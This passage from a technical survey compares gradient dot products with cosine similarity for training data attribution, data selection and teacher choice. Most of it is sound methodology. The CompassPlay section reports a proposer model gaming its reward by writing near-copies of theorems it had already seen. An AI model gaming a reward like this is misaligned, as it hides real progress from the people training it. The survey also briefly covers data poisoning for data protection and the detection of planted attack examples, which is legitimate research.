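Cancellation may also explain the opposite result in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) were looking for words to insert into public text so that models trained on it would learn misleading associations. They trained a small recurrent network to classify reviews and tweets by sentiment, and summed each token's embedding gradients over ten passes through the data. The sums had smaller norms for more frequent tokens.

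Under gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, this total is proportional to the distance between where the embedding started and where it ended. "Movie" appears in both good and bad reviews, so its gradients should largely cancel and leave its embedding near where it started. The embedding of a director's name that appears mostly in praise should keep moving in the same direction. The network was trained with a variant of Adam, so this proportionality is only approximate.

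The rare groups may also score higher partly because they contain many more tokens. Java and colleagues define a group's score as the sum of its members' norms, and their plot may show these sums. Their theoretical explanation is weak. It assumes the gradient is proportional to the information in one occurrence of a token, which is $-\log(f/N)$ for a token that occurs $f$ times among $N$, but the quantity they measured adds up all $f$ occurrences.

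Rare tokens have large gradients partly because they get little training. Their parameters receive few useful updates, so the model keeps predicting them badly, and each new occurrence still has a large gradient. Training data attribution usually scores individual examples at a saved checkpoint, so the norm per occurrence is the relevant one there.

### Tracing private data with adjusted influence functions

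A few tokens with large gradients can dominate a sequence gradient, and Liu and Yang show how much this can harm attribution. They wanted to find the training text that had taught a language model a piece of personal information. They generated short biographies of invented people, each containing a date of birth, an email address, a phone number and a postal address. They trained models on the biographies and on 60% of a set of questions about these details, then asked the remaining questions. For every correct answer, an attribution method had to rank the biography of the person asked about first among the training texts.

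To check that the biography was the source, they retrained a model with individual biographies left out. For 100 people, removing the expected biography changed the loss on the correct answers more than removing any other did.

Existing influence functions kept returning training texts that contained tokens with large gradient norms, whatever the question. The correction, called HAIF, divides each token gradient in the candidate by its own norm, adds up the results, and divides the total by its norm:

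$$u = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}, \qquad \text{score} = g(z')\cdot\frac{u}{\|u\|}.$$

The target's norm is the same for every candidate, so this ranks the candidates by the cosine between $g(z')$ and $u$. Ordinary cosine similarity normalises only after adding the raw token gradients, when the large ones have already determined the direction of the sum. Suppose a candidate has one surprising token with gradient (10, 0) and nine tokens that each have gradient (0, 1), and the target's gradient points along (0, 1). The raw sum is (10, 9), which has a cosine of 0.67 with the target. Normalising each token's gradient first gives a sum of (1, 9) and a cosine of 0.99.

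The share of answers that each method traced to the right biography was:

| Method | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Best existing influence function | 21.9% | 25.9% |
| Normalising the token gradients only | 94.1% | 68.1% |
| HAIF, normalising the tokens and then their sum | 95.6% | 78.8% |

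Almost all of the improvement on GPT-2 comes from normalising the tokens. On Qwen1.5, normalising the sum adds another 11 percentage points.

A harder version of the task replaced the facts with clues, so a biography might give a birthday as New Year while the model had to answer "01/01". HAIF's accuracy was 50.0% on the same GPT-2 model but only 13.3% on the same Qwen1.5 model, compared with 17.1% and 10.0% for the best existing methods. These scores are harder to interpret because retraining identified the expected biography for only 13% of correct answers. The model needed other training texts to connect the clue with the answer.

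Liu and Yang also traced passages from a Chinese web corpus back to the training texts they came from. When the passage began at the start of its text, cosine similarity and two of the existing influence functions did about as well as HAIF, because the passage and its source shared the opening tokens, whose large gradients pointed to the right text. When the passage began later in the text, every method except HAIF lost accuracy. High-norm tokens in a training text therefore make tracing less accurate unless the passage contains them too.

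Liu and Yang's explanation is that influence functions overestimate the effect of tokens with large gradients. In a logistic regression on images of digits, the error in the estimated parameter change grew linearly with the gradient norm. But the estimate also scales with the norm, so its relative error could be the same for small and large gradients. A better test was to remove 100 tokens from the training data, one at a time, and retrain a language model. Some tokens with large gradients had little or no effect on the final parameters. This supports the explanation, though 100 tokens from ten texts is a small sample.

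Liu and Yang never sorted the troublesome tokens by frequency, so their results don't show that these tokens were rare. Their observation about opening tokens suggests that lack of context was at least part of the cause. Weighting tokens by corpus frequency would be a poor substitute for HAIF, because it would reduce the weight of a rare name that the model had learned to predict and leave the weight of a poorly predicted common word unchanged.

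## What does cosine similarity remove, and does removing it help?

The number of tokens in a sequence affects the norm of its gradient, and so does how well the model predicts them. Cosine similarity takes the norm out of the comparison. If $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers,

$$\cos\big(a\,g(z),\; b\,g(z')\big) = \frac{ab\; g(z)\cdot g(z')}{ab\;\|g(z)\|\,\|g(z')\|} = \cos\big(g(z),\, g(z')\big).$$

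Multiplying either gradient by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged. A negative multiplier, such as the advantage assigned to a wrong response in reinforcement learning, reverses the cosine's sign.

For a sequence of length $T$, the sum-reduced gradient is $T$ times the mean-reduced gradient, so two sequences have the same cosine under both reductions. Other corrections that rescale a whole gradient also cancel, including the factor of $\log T$ that Panigrahi and colleagues use. A researcher who compares single sequences by cosine therefore doesn't need to know how the norm depends on sequence length.

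Cosine similarity only removes multipliers that apply to the whole gradient. HAIF, which Liu and Yang used to trace private data, gives each token gradient its own multiplier, so it changes the cosine. Adam also changes it, because it uses a separate multiplier for each parameter.

### What each method holds fixed

The one-step formula uses the same learning rate for every candidate, so candidates with larger gradients move the weights further. Normalising effectively gives each candidate its own learning rate, and the methods differ in how they set it.

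Dividing the dot product by the candidate's norm makes every candidate move the weights by the same distance:

$$\frac{g(z')\cdot g(z)}{\|g(z)\|}.$$

Dividing by the target's norm as well gives the cosine. With one target and one checkpoint, this second division cannot change the ranking of candidates, because it divides every score by the same number.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe another option, which is to choose the learning rate so that the step lowers the candidate's own loss by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers that loss by about $\eta\,\|g(z)\|^2$, so the learning rate has to be $\varepsilon/\|g(z)\|^2$. The target's loss then falls by

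$$\varepsilon\;\frac{g(z')\cdot g(z)}{\|g(z)\|^2}.$$

The choice of divisor can decide which candidate wins. Take a target with gradient (4, 3) and three candidates:

| Candidate gradient | Dot product | Divided by the candidate's norm | Divided by its squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

Each candidate ranks first in one column. The last two point in the same direction, so their cosine scores are equal, but the larger ranks higher by dot product and the smaller ranks higher when the dot product is divided by the squared norm. Dividing by the squared norm is risky when the model already predicts a candidate almost perfectly, because the candidate's gradient is then tiny and lowering its loss by a fixed amount would take a step too large for the linear approximation. Bacha and George use the cosine in their experiments.

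Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, normalise influence functions. Their method limits how much a candidate may change the loss on the training data as a whole. An influence function assumes that giving the candidate a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g(z)$, where $H$ is the Hessian. To first order, the loss on another training example $x$ then changes by $-\varepsilon\, g(x)^\top H^{-1} g(z)$. Squaring this and averaging over the training set gives

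$$\varepsilon^2\, g(z)^\top H^{-1} F H^{-1} g(z),$$

where $F$ is the average of $g(x)g(x)^\top$. If $F$ is close to $H$, a common approximation for classifiers that fit their data well, this simplifies to $\varepsilon^2\, g(z)^\top H^{-1} g(z)$. Holding it fixed for every candidate gives the score

$$\frac{g(z')^\top H^{-1} g(z)}{\sqrt{g(z)^\top H^{-1} g(z)}}.$$

For a single target, RelatIF ranks candidates by the cosine between the preconditioned gradients $H^{-1/2}g(z)$ and $H^{-1/2}g(z')$. A mislabelled image that changes the model's predictions everywhere has a large denominator and moves down the ranking, while an example that affects little besides the target moves up.

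### Several checkpoints or several targets

The target's norm starts to matter once a method adds up scores from several checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, replace each dot product in TracIn's sum with a cosine:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i \cos\big(g_i(z),\, g_i(z')\big).$$

GAS, short for gradient aggregated similarity, is a method for finding training examples that an attacker has planted. TracIn tended to miss these examples because the network learned them quickly, after which their loss and gradients were small.

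Suppose the target's gradient has norm 10 at an early checkpoint and 0.1 at a late one. Two candidates have gradients of norm 1 at both. Candidate A's cosine similarity with the target is 0.2 early and 0.1 late, and candidate B's is 0.1 early and 0.9 late. With equal learning rates, the dot products add up to 2.01 for A and 1.09 for B, so A ranks higher, almost entirely because of the early checkpoint. The cosines add up to 0.3 for A and 1.0 for B, so B ranks higher. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that the target's norm is usually largest early in training, or when the model's current prediction conflicts with its final one. Dividing by this norm gives more weight to the checkpoints at which the model already makes the prediction the researcher wants to explain.

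They also propose normalising each layer's gradient separately. In a network they trained on images, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the target's gradient norm. An ordinary cosine over all the parameters therefore depends mostly on those two layers. Normalising by layer prevents this, but it changes the gradient's direction because each layer gets its own multiplier.

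When candidates are compared with the average gradient of several targets, the targets with the largest gradient norms dominate that average unless each gradient is normalised first. In LESS, Xia and colleagues divide the target examples into subtasks and normalise only after averaging the raw gradients within each subtask. If two targets have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the first and 0.10 with the second. Normalising each gradient before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both.

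Averaging gradients before taking the cosine with a candidate also makes the result depend again on the choice between sum and mean reduction. Short targets tend to dominate the average under mean reduction, and long targets under sum reduction.

The average of the raw gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so it is the right vector for lowering that loss. Normalising each gradient before averaging makes every target count equally. For LESS, this choice affects MMLU, which has five target examples per subtask, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which has three. It does not affect TydiQA, a multilingual test of answering questions about a passage, because each language has only one target example.

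LESS scores each candidate by its best match across subtasks, so dividing by the norm of each subtask's average gradient helps. Without this division, the subtask with the largest average gradient could determine most candidates' scores.

### Plausible explanations

Cosine similarity did better than the raw dot product in each of the main comparisons, but the tests measure different things. Most date from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are small or old by current standards. They help explain why researchers adopted cosine similarity but are weaker evidence of how it performs on the latest models.

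Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, wanted to justify a classifier's decision by showing the user a similar training example. They required the top-ranked example to belong to the class that the model had predicted, because "this is a cat because that dog looked similar" is not a convincing explanation. A second test merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on these, and required the top-ranked example to come from the same original class. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and small neural networks, and repeated each test ten times with 500 test examples. The average success rates were:

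| Score | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.6% | 75% |

Extreme gradient norms explain much of the difference. In a small network trained on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, few training images had very large gradient norms, yet the influence function and the dot product selected only those images. The same few images repeatedly ranked first for test images of different classes.

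Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity fixed most of the low scores, but not all. On handwritten digits, it raised the influence function's success on the same-class test from 9% to 82% in a small network. On CIFAR10, the score rose only from 10%, which is what guessing would get, to 12%, so the influence function had a problem there other than extreme norms. For logistic regression, the raw dot product already scored 100% on three of the six datasets, so cosine similarity could not improve those scores.

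The same-class test also favours gradients because they contain the label. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the cosine between two gradients is

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs and $r$ and $r'$ are the gradients at the logits. If two examples have the same label, every entry of $r$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $r'$, so $\cos(r,r')$ cannot be negative. With different labels it can be. A score can therefore do well on this test partly by recognising that two labels match.

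The merged test has only two labels, so $\cos(r,r')$ is exactly 1 when two examples have the same label and -1 when they don't. It does not distinguish a cat from a frog if both are in the same merged class, and on its own it did no better than chance. The rise from 40% to 75% on this test is therefore better evidence for cosine than the near-perfect score on the other test.

Neither test measures whether the chosen example caused the prediction. A mislabelled photograph of a dog may have affected the model's prediction for a cat more than any photograph of a cat did, but a score that chose it would fail both tests. Barshan and colleagues found that influence functions tended to return atypical or misclassified examples unrelated to the test case, while their own method, RelatIF, returned examples that seemed more specific to it. But they say that the two methods can't be compared in absolute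 terms, because someone who suspects errors in the training data may want to see both lists.

### Effects on the model's predictions

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the rankings by retraining. They took a network trained on eight of the CIFAR10 classes and trained it further to separate the other two. Then they chose a test image that the network sometimes got wrong, removed the training images that a method ranked as most influential on it, and trained 20 new models on the rest. If the ranking is good, the removed images are ones that supported the right answer, so more of the new models should get the test image wrong.

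Averaged over five pairs of classes, the normalised methods did at least as well as the originals whatever fraction of the data was removed. Normalising by layer usually worked best. For influence functions, the advantage of normalising shrank as more images were removed, while GAS kept its lead over TracIn. This is more direct evidence than Hanawa and colleagues' tests because it measures what happens to the prediction without the chosen images. However, the images are removed in groups, and a method could pick a good group without accurately estimating any one image's influence.

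At a much larger scale, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the training texts behind factual answers from a language model with eight billion parameters. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and then all 365 million web passages in the model's training data, for 5,415 facts. They measured how often a text stating the fact appeared among the top ten results. They also trained the finished model for a single step on each of the top ten texts separately, and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer.

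| Texts searched | Score | Fact stated in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Dot product | 11% | +0.35% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Cosine similarity | 36% | +0.65% |
| Web passages | Dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Web passages | Cosine similarity | 39% | +1.95% |

In the search of web passages, both scores also corrected for the typical size of each parameter's gradient. The full method, TrackStar, also corrects for directions that many gradients share, and it reached 52% and +2.11%.

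Normalising made far more difference for the web passages, which had up to 2,048 tokens, than for single sentences. Chang and colleagues sum the token gradients, so long texts tend to have large norms. Without normalising, the top results were often long and irrelevant. Xia and colleagues average the token gradients instead, which favoured short texts. Cosine similarity corrected both biases.

The last column of the table measures the effect of one training step, which the dot product is supposed to estimate. Surprisingly, the texts chosen by cosine had larger effects than those chosen by the dot product. Chang and colleagues note that one might have expected normalising to lower these numbers, and conclude that it removes noise from the scores.

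Some of that noise could come from random projection, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and adds a random error to every dot product. For an ordinary random projection, the typical error is about 1/256 of the product of the two norms. An unrelated text with 100 times the usual norm could easily get the same score as one with the usual norm and a cosine of 0.4. In a search of 365 million passages, even rare errors of this kind could fill the top ten. Dividing by the norms makes the typical error the same for every candidate.

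The linear approximation is another likely source of error, since it is least accurate for the largest gradients. The optimiser may also contribute, because if it limits the size of each update, a text with a very large gradient moves the weights less than the dot product implies. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them the dot product could give a worse ranking even if it is the right quantity in principle.

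A method's success at finding texts that state a fact is weak evidence that it measures which texts influence the model. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, searched the web passages and ranked a text stating the fact in its top ten for 85% of facts. But training on its results raised the answer's probability by only 0.83%, less than half as much as training on the results chosen by cosine similarity.

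TrackStar still retrieved some irrelevant passages after normalisation. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top results was a web page that repeated many times that an entry was available in English. Chang and colleagues suspect that slightly relevant statements can add up when a passage repeats them. Dividing the whole sequence's gradient by its norm cannot undo such a build-up, because the token gradients have already been summed. Liu and Yang therefore normalised the token gradients before adding them up.

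### Training on the selected data

For data selection, a score is useful if training on the examples it chooses gives a better model. Xia and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 5% of their pool of instruction data for Llama-2-7B. They report the model's score on each test and the average number of tokens in the selected examples:

| Test | Random | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
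| MMLU | 46.5 (105.4 tokens) | 47.3 (11.3 tokens) | 50.2 (15.1 tokens) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105.4 tokens) | 52.3 (19.7 tokens) | 56.2 (44.4 tokens) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105.4 tokens) | 37.4 (19.0 tokens) | 41.5 (101.2 tokens) |

On TydiQA and BBH, selecting by dot product gave slightly worse results than selecting at random. Selecting by cosine scored highest on all three tests, 2.9 to 4.1 points above the dot product. The comparison has no error bars, so differences of a point or less, such as the one between random selection and the dot product on MMLU, may be due to chance.

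Part of cosine's gain could come from training on more text. Each method selected the same number of examples, but on BBH those chosen by cosine contained about five times as many tokens as those chosen by the dot product. BBH also requires worked-out answers, which a model is unlikely to learn from the dot product's 19-token examples. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. On MMLU the two methods selected almost equally short examples, and cosine still led by 2.9 points. The random examples there were seven times as long as those chosen by cosine and gave a worse model.

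The MMLU row also shows that cosine similarity doesn't simply restore the pool's average length. MMLU's answers are single letters, and most of the examples LESS selected for it came from FLAN V2, one of the four collections in the pool. Short examples may suit this test, but they may also score well because their answers have the same format as MMLU's, and using cosine similarity doesn't rule that out.

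*CompassPlay* (2026) includes a more recent comparison. In its main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter language model writes programming tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity between the solver's gradient on a new task and its average gradient on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

The researchers compared the dot product with cosine similarity as a reward by running each version once for 200 steps with the same random seed. Both runs used estimated gradients of the reinforcement-learning objective instead of the main method's cross-entropy gradients. The dot product led on mathematics until around step 160, then fell behind. Over the last 50 steps, cosine similarity averaged 58.3% on programming and 48.1% on mathematics, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the dot product.

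One run of each is weak evidence. Across three runs of the main method with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on programming and 2.9 on mathematics, so the three-point lead on mathematics could easily be luck. The 2.3-point lead on programming is harder to dismiss, although runs with estimated gradients may vary more than the main method did. The result also depends on when training stops, since at step 100 the dot product would have looked better for mathematics.

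Unlike the other studies, this one uses the score to train the proposer that generates the candidates. A proposer rewarded by the dot product can increase its reward by writing tasks with larger gradients, even if those gradients are no better aligned with the target. This would fit the dot product's late decline, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Cosine prevents the proposer from gaining in this way, but the proposer can still score well by copying. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient on that proof was the target. A copy of the theorem has almost the same gradient, so its cosine is close to 1. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies of the ones the proposer had seen. Multiplying the cosine by a measure of how much the wording had changed brought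 that share below 0.5%.

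## What is lost when magnitude is dropped?

Cosine similarity ranks candidate examples as if each moved the weights by the same distance. In ordinary training the distances differ, and an example whose gradient points in the same direction as the target's can still have almost no effect on the target if that gradient is small.

### Effect size

Take a target whose gradient has norm 1, two candidates, and a learning rate of 0.01:

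| Candidate | Norm | Cosine with target | Dot product | Predicted change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | -0.0100 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | -0.0009 |

Cosine similarity ranks B above A, although a step on A would lower the target's loss 11 times as much. A therefore did more for the target, but it is not obviously the better example to train on, because 99% of its gradient's squared norm is perpendicular to the target's gradient and changes something else.

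The optimiser affects how much this matters. Because Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, multiplying every gradient in a run by a constant barely changes Adam's updates. Training only on examples like B would therefore move the weights about as far as training only on examples like A. This helps explain why selecting data by cosine can work when the model then trains only on the selected examples. Panigrahi and colleagues likewise consider the norm less relevant than the direction when training uses adaptive optimisers and normalisation layers. But in a batch that contains both A and B, B hardly affects the step because A's gradient is 100 times as large.

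### Examples the model has already learned

A gradient shrinks as the model learns the example. For a single token, let $\varepsilon = 1 - p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to wrong tokens, and let $q_j$ be wrong token $j$'s share of it. The gradient at the hidden state is then

$$\nabla_h\ell = \varepsilon\Big(\sum_{j\neq y} q_j w_j - w_y\Big).$$

Normalising the gradient cancels $\varepsilon$. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one case and 0.999 in another, with everything else in the formula equal. The second gradient is 500 times smaller but has the same direction, so cosine similarity can't show whether the model still has anything to learn from an example.

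If a model has almost memorised a worked solution, most of the small gradient that remains could come from trivial choices, such as whether a sentence begins with "So" or "Therefore". Normalising gives this gradient the same weight as the gradient from a problem the model cannot solve.

An extreme case occurs in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO when all the responses to a question are correct, or all are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. If the loss has no other part, the gradient is zero and its cosine with any other gradient is undefined. If the loss includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as GRPO's often does, the whole gradient comes from that penalty, and normalising scales it up to unit length.

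Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, deal with this by putting back part of the magnitude. Their method selects questions for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each question eight times, and its success rate $p$ gives the question a learnability of $V = p(1-p)$, which is zero if the model always or never succeeds and highest if it succeeds half the time. The score for a pair of questions is

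$$S_{ij} = V_i\,V_j\,\cos(g_i, g_j).$$

Each question's final score is its average over the whole training set, so the method favors questions that are both learnable and typical of the set.

The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from a simplified case with one correct and one wrong response. Their advantages are $1-p$ and $-p$, and the expected gradient is $p(1-p)\,d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two responses' logit gradients. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question that the model solves once in eight attempts has 44% of the maximum weight in LearnAlign, but the same argument would give it 66% under GRPO. The norm of $d$ also varies between questions, but LearnAlign leaves it out, along with the effect of response length.

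The researchers selected 1,000 questions out of 17,000 and trained Qwen2.5-3B on them for 2,000 steps. The scores on three mathematics tests were:

| Questions selected by | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 81.3 | 63.6 | 34.8 |
| Learnability only | 82.9 | 65.0 | 33.4 |
| Both | 83.8 | 67.8 | 36.9 |
| No selection (all questions, 2,174 steps) | 83.6 | 65.8 | 31.0 |

The combination also came first among the three selection methods with a seven-billion-parameter model, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Some of these leads could be due to chance, since changing the questions used for a short warm-up run moved the smaller model's scores by up to 1.9 points. The consistency across tests is stronger evidence than any single gap. In a separate experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on GSM8K with 1,000 questions selected by cosine alone, the same as with random selection,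 and 77.5% with the combination.

When Li and colleagues selected questions by the raw dot product, which includes the gradient norm, they got much shorter responses and lower accuracy than with LearnAlign. The success rate indicates how much is left to learn and, unlike the norm, does not depend on the number of tokens in the response.

### Adding up contributions

A training step uses the sum of the gradients in a batch, up to a constant. Dot products carry over to this sum:

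$$g(z')\cdot\sum_i g(z_i) = \sum_i g(z')\cdot g(z_i).$$

If a batch consists of candidates A and B, their dot products with the target, 1.0 and 0.09, add up to the whole batch's dot product of 1.09. Their cosines add up to 1.0, but the cosine between the batch gradient and the target is only 0.11. So we can use dot products, but not cosines, to divide the effect of a step among the examples.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) relies on this property. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the change in payoff when that member joins, averaged over the possible subsets of the other members. Computing it for training data would normally require retraining the model on a huge number of subsets.

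In-Run Data Shapley, their method, applies the idea to one training step at a time. The payoff of a subset $S$ of the batch is the change in the target's loss if the step uses only the examples in $S$:

$$U(S) = \ell\Big(z';\,\theta - \eta\sum_{z\in S} g(z)\Big) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx -\eta\sum_{z\in S} g(z')\cdot g(z).$$

To first order, adding $z$ to any subset changes the payoff by $-\eta\, g(z')\cdot g(z)$, whatever else the subset contains. The average over all subsets is therefore the same number and can be computed without enumerating them. Summing these values over all the steps in which $z$ appeared gives the ideal form of TracIn, so the scores of all the examples again add up to the total change in the target's loss, up to approximation error. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, that error was generally below 10% per step. A second-order version reduced it to below 4% by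 including interactions between examples, so that copies of the same text share the credit.

The method takes only slightly longer than ordinary training. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and the error backpropagated to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the errors, and training already computes all four vectors.

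Additive scores can be summed over a whole source. Wang and colleagues found that, for a mathematical text, arXiv papers contributed far out of proportion to their share of the training data. General web pages helped in the first few iterations, then had a negative effect, and finally had almost none. They also found that about 16% of the texts had a negative total on a general validation set. Retraining without those texts brought the model to a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations.

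At any single step, the cosine and the dot product have the same sign, so both would flag the same texts as harmful. But their sums over a training run can have opposite signs. For example, if a text's dot products with the target gradient are 10 at one step and -0.5 at each of three later steps, they sum to 8.5. If the cosines are 0.2 at the first step and -0.3 at each of the other three, they sum to -0.7, and a filter based on that sum would remove a text that helped overall.

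Wang and colleagues also suggest that such scores could inform payments to the owners of training data. Cosines would be a poor basis for these payments, because a publisher could raise the total of its cosines by up to a factor of ten by cutting every article into ten pieces. If the loss is summed over tokens, the dot products of the pieces add up to the dot product of the whole article, apart from the effect of the context lost in cutting.

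Additivity fails under Adam because the running average in its divisor includes the current batch, so one example's effect depends on which others are in the batch. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restore additivity by treating the optimiser's state as fixed during each step and using a linear approximation of the division. They report a correlation above 0.99 between their scores and the true changes in loss. Scores that assume gradient descent correlated with the true contributions at 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another. An additive score can therefore be inaccurate for Adam, although Wang and colleagues got useful results using gradient descent as a stand-in for it.

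### Pruning data by gradient norm

A norm says nothing about any particular target, but it does limit how much an example can affect one. Since a cosine is never larger than 1,

$$\big|\eta\, g(z')\cdot g(z)\big| \le \eta\,\|g(z')\|\,\|g(z)\|.$$

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) uses this bound to decide which training images can be removed. Its GraNd score is an image's gradient norm at a given stage of training, averaged over several networks with different random starting weights. Training on an image with a small norm can't help the network much on any other image at that stage. A large norm doesn't guarantee that the image will help, because its gradient may be perpendicular to every gradient of interest or cancel against others.

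EL2N, a score that takes less compute, keeps only the norm of the prediction error, which is the gradient at the logits. Paul and colleagues computed it after a few passes through the data and used it to remove half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on the other half were just as accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they could remove a quarter with little or no loss of accuracy. When they removed much more, accuracy dropped sharply, perhaps because whole groups of images had disappeared from the training set.

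The original paper also claimed that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not replicate this and traced the result to a software bug. A request for checkpoint 0 loaded the latest checkpoint, so the supposedly untrained networks had been trained. Pruning by the real scores at initialisation was no better than random pruning, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper. Kirsch did replicate the EL2N result and found that GraNd scores from later in training worked about as well.

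His explanation of the failure helps explain gradient norms in general. In a linear classifier, as in a language model's output matrix, the gradient norm is the norm of the prediction error times the norm of the input. An untrained network's errors are roughly the same size on every image, so the ranking depends mainly on the size of the pixel values. The norm becomes informative only once the network has learned some images and not others.

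### Choosing a teacher

GraNd keeps the examples with large gradients, but small gradients are better when choosing which larger model (the teacher) should write training data for a small model (the student). Panigrahi and colleagues studied this problem by comparing three scores, all computed before training from the student's gradients on a sample of each teacher's solutions.

G-Norm is the average squared gradient norm, corrected for length, and lower is better. A large value suggests that the solutions are bad or far from anything the student would write. G-Vendi discards the norms and measures how widely the gradient directions spread, and higher is better. But nonsense can also score well. When the untrained student served as its own teacher, its nearly random answers had the highest G-Vendi score of all, and the student trained on them reached only 4% accuracy.

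GRACE combines the two. The method divides the questions into ten parts and computes

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^\top\,\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the length-corrected gradient of solution $i$, with its norm intact. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ is the average of $uu^\top$ over the normalised gradients $u$ from the nine parts that do not contain solution $i$, plus a small constant for stability. Its inverse makes a gradient cost more in directions that the other solutions rarely cover. If one direction accounts for half of the normalised gradients' squared norm and another for 1%, a gradient of norm 1 adds about 2 to the sum in the first direction and about 100 in the second. A good teacher has a low score, because its solutions produce small gradients and the larger ones lie in well-covered directions.

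The researchers tested 15 teachers at eight sampling temperatures each (a higher temperature makes the output more random). For the student OLMo-1B on GSM8K, the results were:

| Score | Uses | Rank correlation with the student's final accuracy | Accuracy lost by following the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Norm | Norms | 0.41 | 9.1 points |
| G-Vendi | Directions | 0.48 | 8.2 points |
| GRACE | Both | 0.74 | 0.1 points |

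For LLaMA-1B, GRACE's correlation reached 0.86. However, G-Norm alone was a better predictor than the combination on an easy variant of a harder mathematics test. GRACE can also fail when an example is too easy to predict. When a teacher repeats itself, its text becomes more and more predictable, so the student's gradients shrink and the score looks good even if the student learns nothing.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) indirectly supports preferring small gradients. For each instruction, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from several models and kept those to which the model they were about to train gave the highest probability. On average over coding and mathematics tests, this beat training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model they used, by 3.6 points for Mistral-7B and 2.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B. They did not compute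 gradients, but high-probability tokens generally have small ones.

These results are compatible with GraNd's because the selection task is different. When a researcher prunes a set of photographs, a small norm means the network already classifies the image well, so the image is redundant. When the questions are fixed and only the answers vary, a large norm often means an answer is wrong or written in an unfamiliar style. LearnAlign favors questions in the middle of the range. A larger norm makes the step on an example larger but does not reliably make the example more useful.

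### The case for normalising anyway

One argument for normalising is that the largest norms often belong to examples that can make training worse. Paul and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N and trained networks on a window of 40% of them at a time, starting with the lowest scores and moving up. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards higher-scoring images, but fell once it included the very highest scores. The best window left out about 500 images at the top, and it left out more when they gave 10% of the images random labels. The highest-scoring images tended to be mislabelled, unusual for their class, or photographed from odd angles.

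Short text has the same effect on a ranking for a different reason. The raw dot product favoured short answers in both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Normalising prevents all of these examples from dominating, but it also reduces the weight of examples whose gradients are large because the model has a lot to learn from them. These include some outliers. Paul and colleagues note that memorising the only example of a rare type can improve a classifier's accuracy on new data.

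Whether a mislabelled image should rank high depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If they want to measure how much an example changed the model, or what share of an improvement it deserves, the ranking should take the gradient's norm into account. The mislabelled image moved the weights a long way, and a ranking that ignores the norm misrepresents its effect on training.

Cosine similarity is the right measure for finding examples that push the model in the same direction as the target, since it prevents unrelated examples from scoring highly just because their gradients are huge.

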